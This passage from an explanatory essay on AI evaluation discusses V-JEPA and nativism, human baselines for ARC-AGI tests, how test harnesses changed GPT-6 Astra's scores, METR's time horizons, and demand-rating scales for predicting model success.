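Every network in these studies also has biases that people chose. V-JEPA's designers decided what to hide, how to measure errors and how to keep the representations from collapsing. Untrained copies scored close to chance on IntPhys, so those choices don't contain any knowledge of objects, but they affect what training can produce. When Aw and colleagues hid 45 per cent of both frames instead of most of the second, their network did substantially worse. They describe their position as a kind of "architectural nativism", in which the learning method and the procedures for using it are innate while the knowledge itself comes from experience. Their built-in procedures include the one for outlining a mug by shifting one patch. A brain would need some equivalent, which evolution could supply without encoding any facts about mugs.

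The choice of data matters too. V-JEPA learned almost nothing about physics from the collection of short clips of hands moving things. That collection has more than 200 hours of video, at about four seconds a clip, yet 128 hours of tutorials were enough for good scores. People who film tutorials keep the camera on the important object and show each step in order, so they do some of the learner's work. Writers do even more, since a text may state that dropped cups break. Video from a child's head camera is closer to raw experience, but the child has still chosen where to look.

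These results count against the strongest form of nativism, which holds that babies must be born with detailed beliefs about objects. They fit a weaker form, in which evolution supplies a good way of learning and perhaps a few expectations that speed it up. The difference affects how broadly a system can learn, because one that learns its physics from experience might adapt to a different kind of world. Nobody seems to have tried training V-JEPA on videos of the unnatural world that the chicks never adjusted to, where objects always reappear from behind the wrong screen. If the network adjusted, its expectations would limit its learning less than the chicks' expectations limited theirs.

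## Human performance as a yardstick for AI

You can compare a machine with people without deciding whether either has general intelligence. For example, a school that wants a program to mark essays needs to know whether it marks them as well as teachers do. That requires a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same test as the machine. The result can depend as much on who those people were and how the researchers treated them as on the machine.

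### Which people?

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a test of the same name, a set of small video games without instructions, and describes trials with 486 members of the public in San Francisco. They had no special training and could try each game only once. Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. The researchers left out sessions in which people raced through the games without much effort, and this exclusion probably raised the human results.

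Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Games that fell short went back to their designers. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this selection rule guaranteed that result. It doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. Many games had six or more solvers, but a game could qualify with only two.

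The scoring uses a different human standard. For each level of a game, the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so on a hard level it may come from the best few players out of ten. If the baseline is $h$ actions and the machine takes $a$, its score for the level is $(h/a)^2$, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent on that level.

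Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a machine matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} = 25\%.$$

People can get low scores under these rules too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the 25 public games with the settings the company prefers. That is about 80 per cent of the average tester's score but less than 40 per cent of the official baseline. OpenAI had an interest in pointing this out, but both comparisons are legitimate.

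Readers can't choose between comparisons of AI with humans unless researchers describe the people they tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks what resources the people could use and how their test differed from the AI's.

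### Puzzles for people and machines

Chollet released the first ARC test in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then make the same change to a new grid. For example, the first grids might contain outlined shapes, and the second grids the same shapes with every closed outline filled in yellow.

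The designers try to give people and machines the same starting point by relying only on core knowledge, such as expectations about objects and simple geometry. The newer games also use basic physics and characters with goals. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so encyclopaedic knowledge would not help.

A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the first competition in 2020 with a score of about 20 per cent. The best entry in 2024 scored 53.5 per cent. In 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first test. More than 400 people tried the new puzzles and averaged 60 per cent, and each puzzle in the foundation's evaluation sets was solved by at least two people. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a top machine score of 3 per cent that May. By March 2026, according to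 *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), even the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 84.7 per cent on the first test and 33.6 per cent on the second.

Some of this progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation noticed that a version of Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for the colours, although its instructions didn't include them. A developer could also have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The model would then need to learn less during the test, so its score would be weaker evidence that it can learn a broad range of tasks.

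ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to practise for. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid, and the player can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The private games, which determine the official scores, also use different mechanics from the public ones.

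The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

The low scores at launch don't show that machines were nearly incapable of learning new things, because the tests were designed to be hard for them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of every ARC test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Low scores on tests designed this way show that some tasks are hard for machines, but not how common those tasks are.

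### Two scores for one model

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same games. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes each screen to the model and returns the model's chosen action to the game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives results for two harnesses and different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
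|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condensed long histories to fit in its memory.

OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

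The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because all the models play under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, though, because the human testers kept their memories between moves.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still far above Sol.

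### What a near-perfect score shows

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. It hadn't been told how to play the games, so the result is good evidence that it can learn a new game's rules from little experience.

Counting actions favours a player who thinks for a long time before moving, and a machine's reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. The testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned a bonus for each one they finished, so they had good reason to try things quickly. People do far better than the machine on cost. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the testers' basic fee came to about $13 for each game they attempted.

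The score also leaves out what the model learned before the test. Chollet's formula for intelligence accounts for this, but outsiders don't know what was in Astra's training data, so they can't tell how efficiently it learned over its whole history.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A person who could master any small puzzle game might still be unable to run a restaurant. The test shows that Astra can learn a wide range of tasks, all of one kind.

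The games also cover a narrow range, which matters for the dispute over whether humans have general intelligence. The designers chose rules that suit human expectations and removed games that too few people could solve, so the collection, like a list of human achievements, leaves out whatever people can't do.

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that a machine can learn things that people can learn quickly. The likeness to humans is more than superficial, because the machine has to discover the rules and act on them. It may do this very differently from a person. But the test can't show whether the machine, or a person, can learn much outside the human range.

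Researchers could build a companion test to find out. They could generate games from short programs, whether or not the rules make sense to people. In one game, a hidden object might always reappear behind the wrong screen. In another, a door might open only when the number of red squares on the whole grid is odd. The researchers would keep the games that some reasonably simple program could learn to win, even if every human tester failed. It would be evidence for Hassabis's view if people learned most of these games, and for LeCun's if they failed at many.

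### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses human performance to measure how difficult tasks are rather than to set a pass mark. In 2025 Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues there introduced the *time horizon*, the time skilled people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

They first find out or estimate how long each task takes people with suitable skills. Then they run the model on the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

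$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b},$$

where $b$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is 60 minutes and $b$ is 1. The model has an 80 per cent chance on a 15-minute task, 50 per cent on a one-hour task and 20 per cent on a four-hour task. The horizon doesn't indicate how long the model itself works, which may be only a few minutes.

The results also depend on which people are timed. When METR timed contractors on some of its own software problems, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. An outsider may spend a day on a fault that the maintainer recognises at once. If METR had used maintainers' times for all its tasks, the models' time horizons would have been much shorter, even though the models would have solved the same tasks.

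Long tasks are expensive to measure because researchers have to pay skilled people to attempt them, and some of those people will fail. METR has timed people on only a few of its longest tasks and relies on estimates for most of the rest. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview already had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

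METR's tasks are mostly about software, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do half of all tasks that take people two working days. The time a task takes people is also only a rough guide to its difficulty. Copying a telephone directory by hand takes much longer than finding the flaw in a subtle proof, but requires far less thought.

### For and against the yardstick

Comparisons with people make a program's performance easier to understand. Few readers know what a score of 0.74 on a test of legal reasoning means, but most have some idea what it means for a program to do as well as a newly qualified solicitor. Such comparisons are also directly relevant to decisions about work, such as whether a school should use a program to mark essays.

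Human success also shows that a task is possible with the information supplied. If no person or machine can finish a game, the game may be broken. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 found unclear rules by watching recordings of people getting stuck. Human performance further proves that a system running on about 20 watts, the power of the human brain, can reach that level, whereas no such proof exists for an ability that nothing has ever shown.

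Comparing a program with a person on a single test can hide an uneven set of abilities. Suppose a program and a nurse both score 70 per cent on a medical exam. The nurse misses the rare diseases, while the program identifies them but sometimes gives a child an adult's dose, so only the nurse is safe to leave in charge of a children's ward.

ARC-AGI-3 has a ceiling, as human percentiles do. It limits the score for each game to 100 per cent, so a future model that needed half as many actions could beat Astra's score of 99.9 by only a tenth of a point. Researchers can report the number of actions separately, as ARC Prize did, but many tests count only right answers.

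Goldfeder and colleagues stress a third objection, that human baselines leave out useful tasks people can't do. Nobody can look at a long string of amino acids and see what shape the protein will take, so a human baseline would add nothing to an evaluation of AlphaFold. Biologists instead judge its predictions against shapes measured in the laboratory.

These objections count against using one human score to measure how broad a system's abilities are, but they don't rule out human baselines for questions about particular jobs.

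### Rating what each task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the single score with a profile. It rates every question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer.

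Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out. The question of where Sally will look for the marble might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for reasoning about quantities. A page of ten easy additions would get a low rating for quantities but a higher one for length. A model that gets each sum right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, gets all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time, though no sum requires harder reasoning than the rest.

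Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce 289,944 ratings of 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, then tested 15 language models on the questions. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions where no other demand was rated higher, plotted the model's success rate against the rating on that scale, and found the level at which the model would succeed half the time. The method resembles METR's but uses a rating instead of working time.

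For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an estimated ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, and got 62 per cent of the relevant questions right. If the researchers had included many more copies of the hardest questions, its percentage would have fallen below 40, but its estimated ability would still have been 4.3. An average score depends on the mix of questions, as it did for the calculator and the person, but the ability estimate depends on that mix much less.

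In the profiles, larger models tended to score higher on knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step did better on logic and quantities. The reasoning models also did better on questions about other minds, although there were only about 300 of these. Many benchmarks did not measure what their names suggest. For example, one section of a civil service exam, supposedly a test of logical reasoning, also required considerable ability on most of the other scales.

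### Predicting success on new tasks

If a model has an ability of 2 on some scale and a question requires 4, the model will probably fail, however strong it is on other scales. Zhou and colleagues tested this idea by training a simple statistical program to predict each model's answers. Its only inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. The researchers compared it with two programs that used the words of the question.

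The table gives the probability that a program predicting a model's success would rate a question the model got right higher than one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Information used | Similar questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Question text, with a specially trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
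| Question text, with a simpler summary of its words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

Predictions based on the ratings were no better than the specially trained language model's on familiar kinds of question, but they were better on unfamiliar ones. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training took 4 seconds for each model, compared with 300 hours for the language model. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success differed from the actual rates by an average of about 4 percentage points.

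A figure of 0.747 still leaves many wrong predictions. The method worked less well for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, with a figure of 0.710 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the collection had too few questions that were hard enough for o1. Much stronger models have appeared since and would need even harder questions. The questions were also all text, and none required a model to explore a new environment, as ARC-AGI-3 does. *Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions.

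The scales depend on people, though not on how other machines perform. The researchers based the abilities partly on human psychology and checked GPT-4o's ratings against levels that five people had agreed on. The correlations between the two averaged 0.86.

The levels are based on how many people could answer a question. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, so nearly everyone can answer at level 1, one person in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. This makes a 3 for logic comparable with a 3 for chemistry, which helps show whether a model's abilities are uneven.

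Zhou and colleagues suggest adding levels up to 10 as machines improve. Of the world's roughly 8 billion people, only about eight could answer a typical question at level 10, and fewer than one could at level 11. Beyond that, the researchers would have to define difficulty another way, such as by the amount of computation a task requires.

Rating difficulty by how often people fail makes the average person's profile even, whatever people are really like. On these scales, that profile would lie between levels 1 and 2 throughout. The scales can therefore show that a machine's abilities are uneven by human standards, but not whether human intelligence is general.
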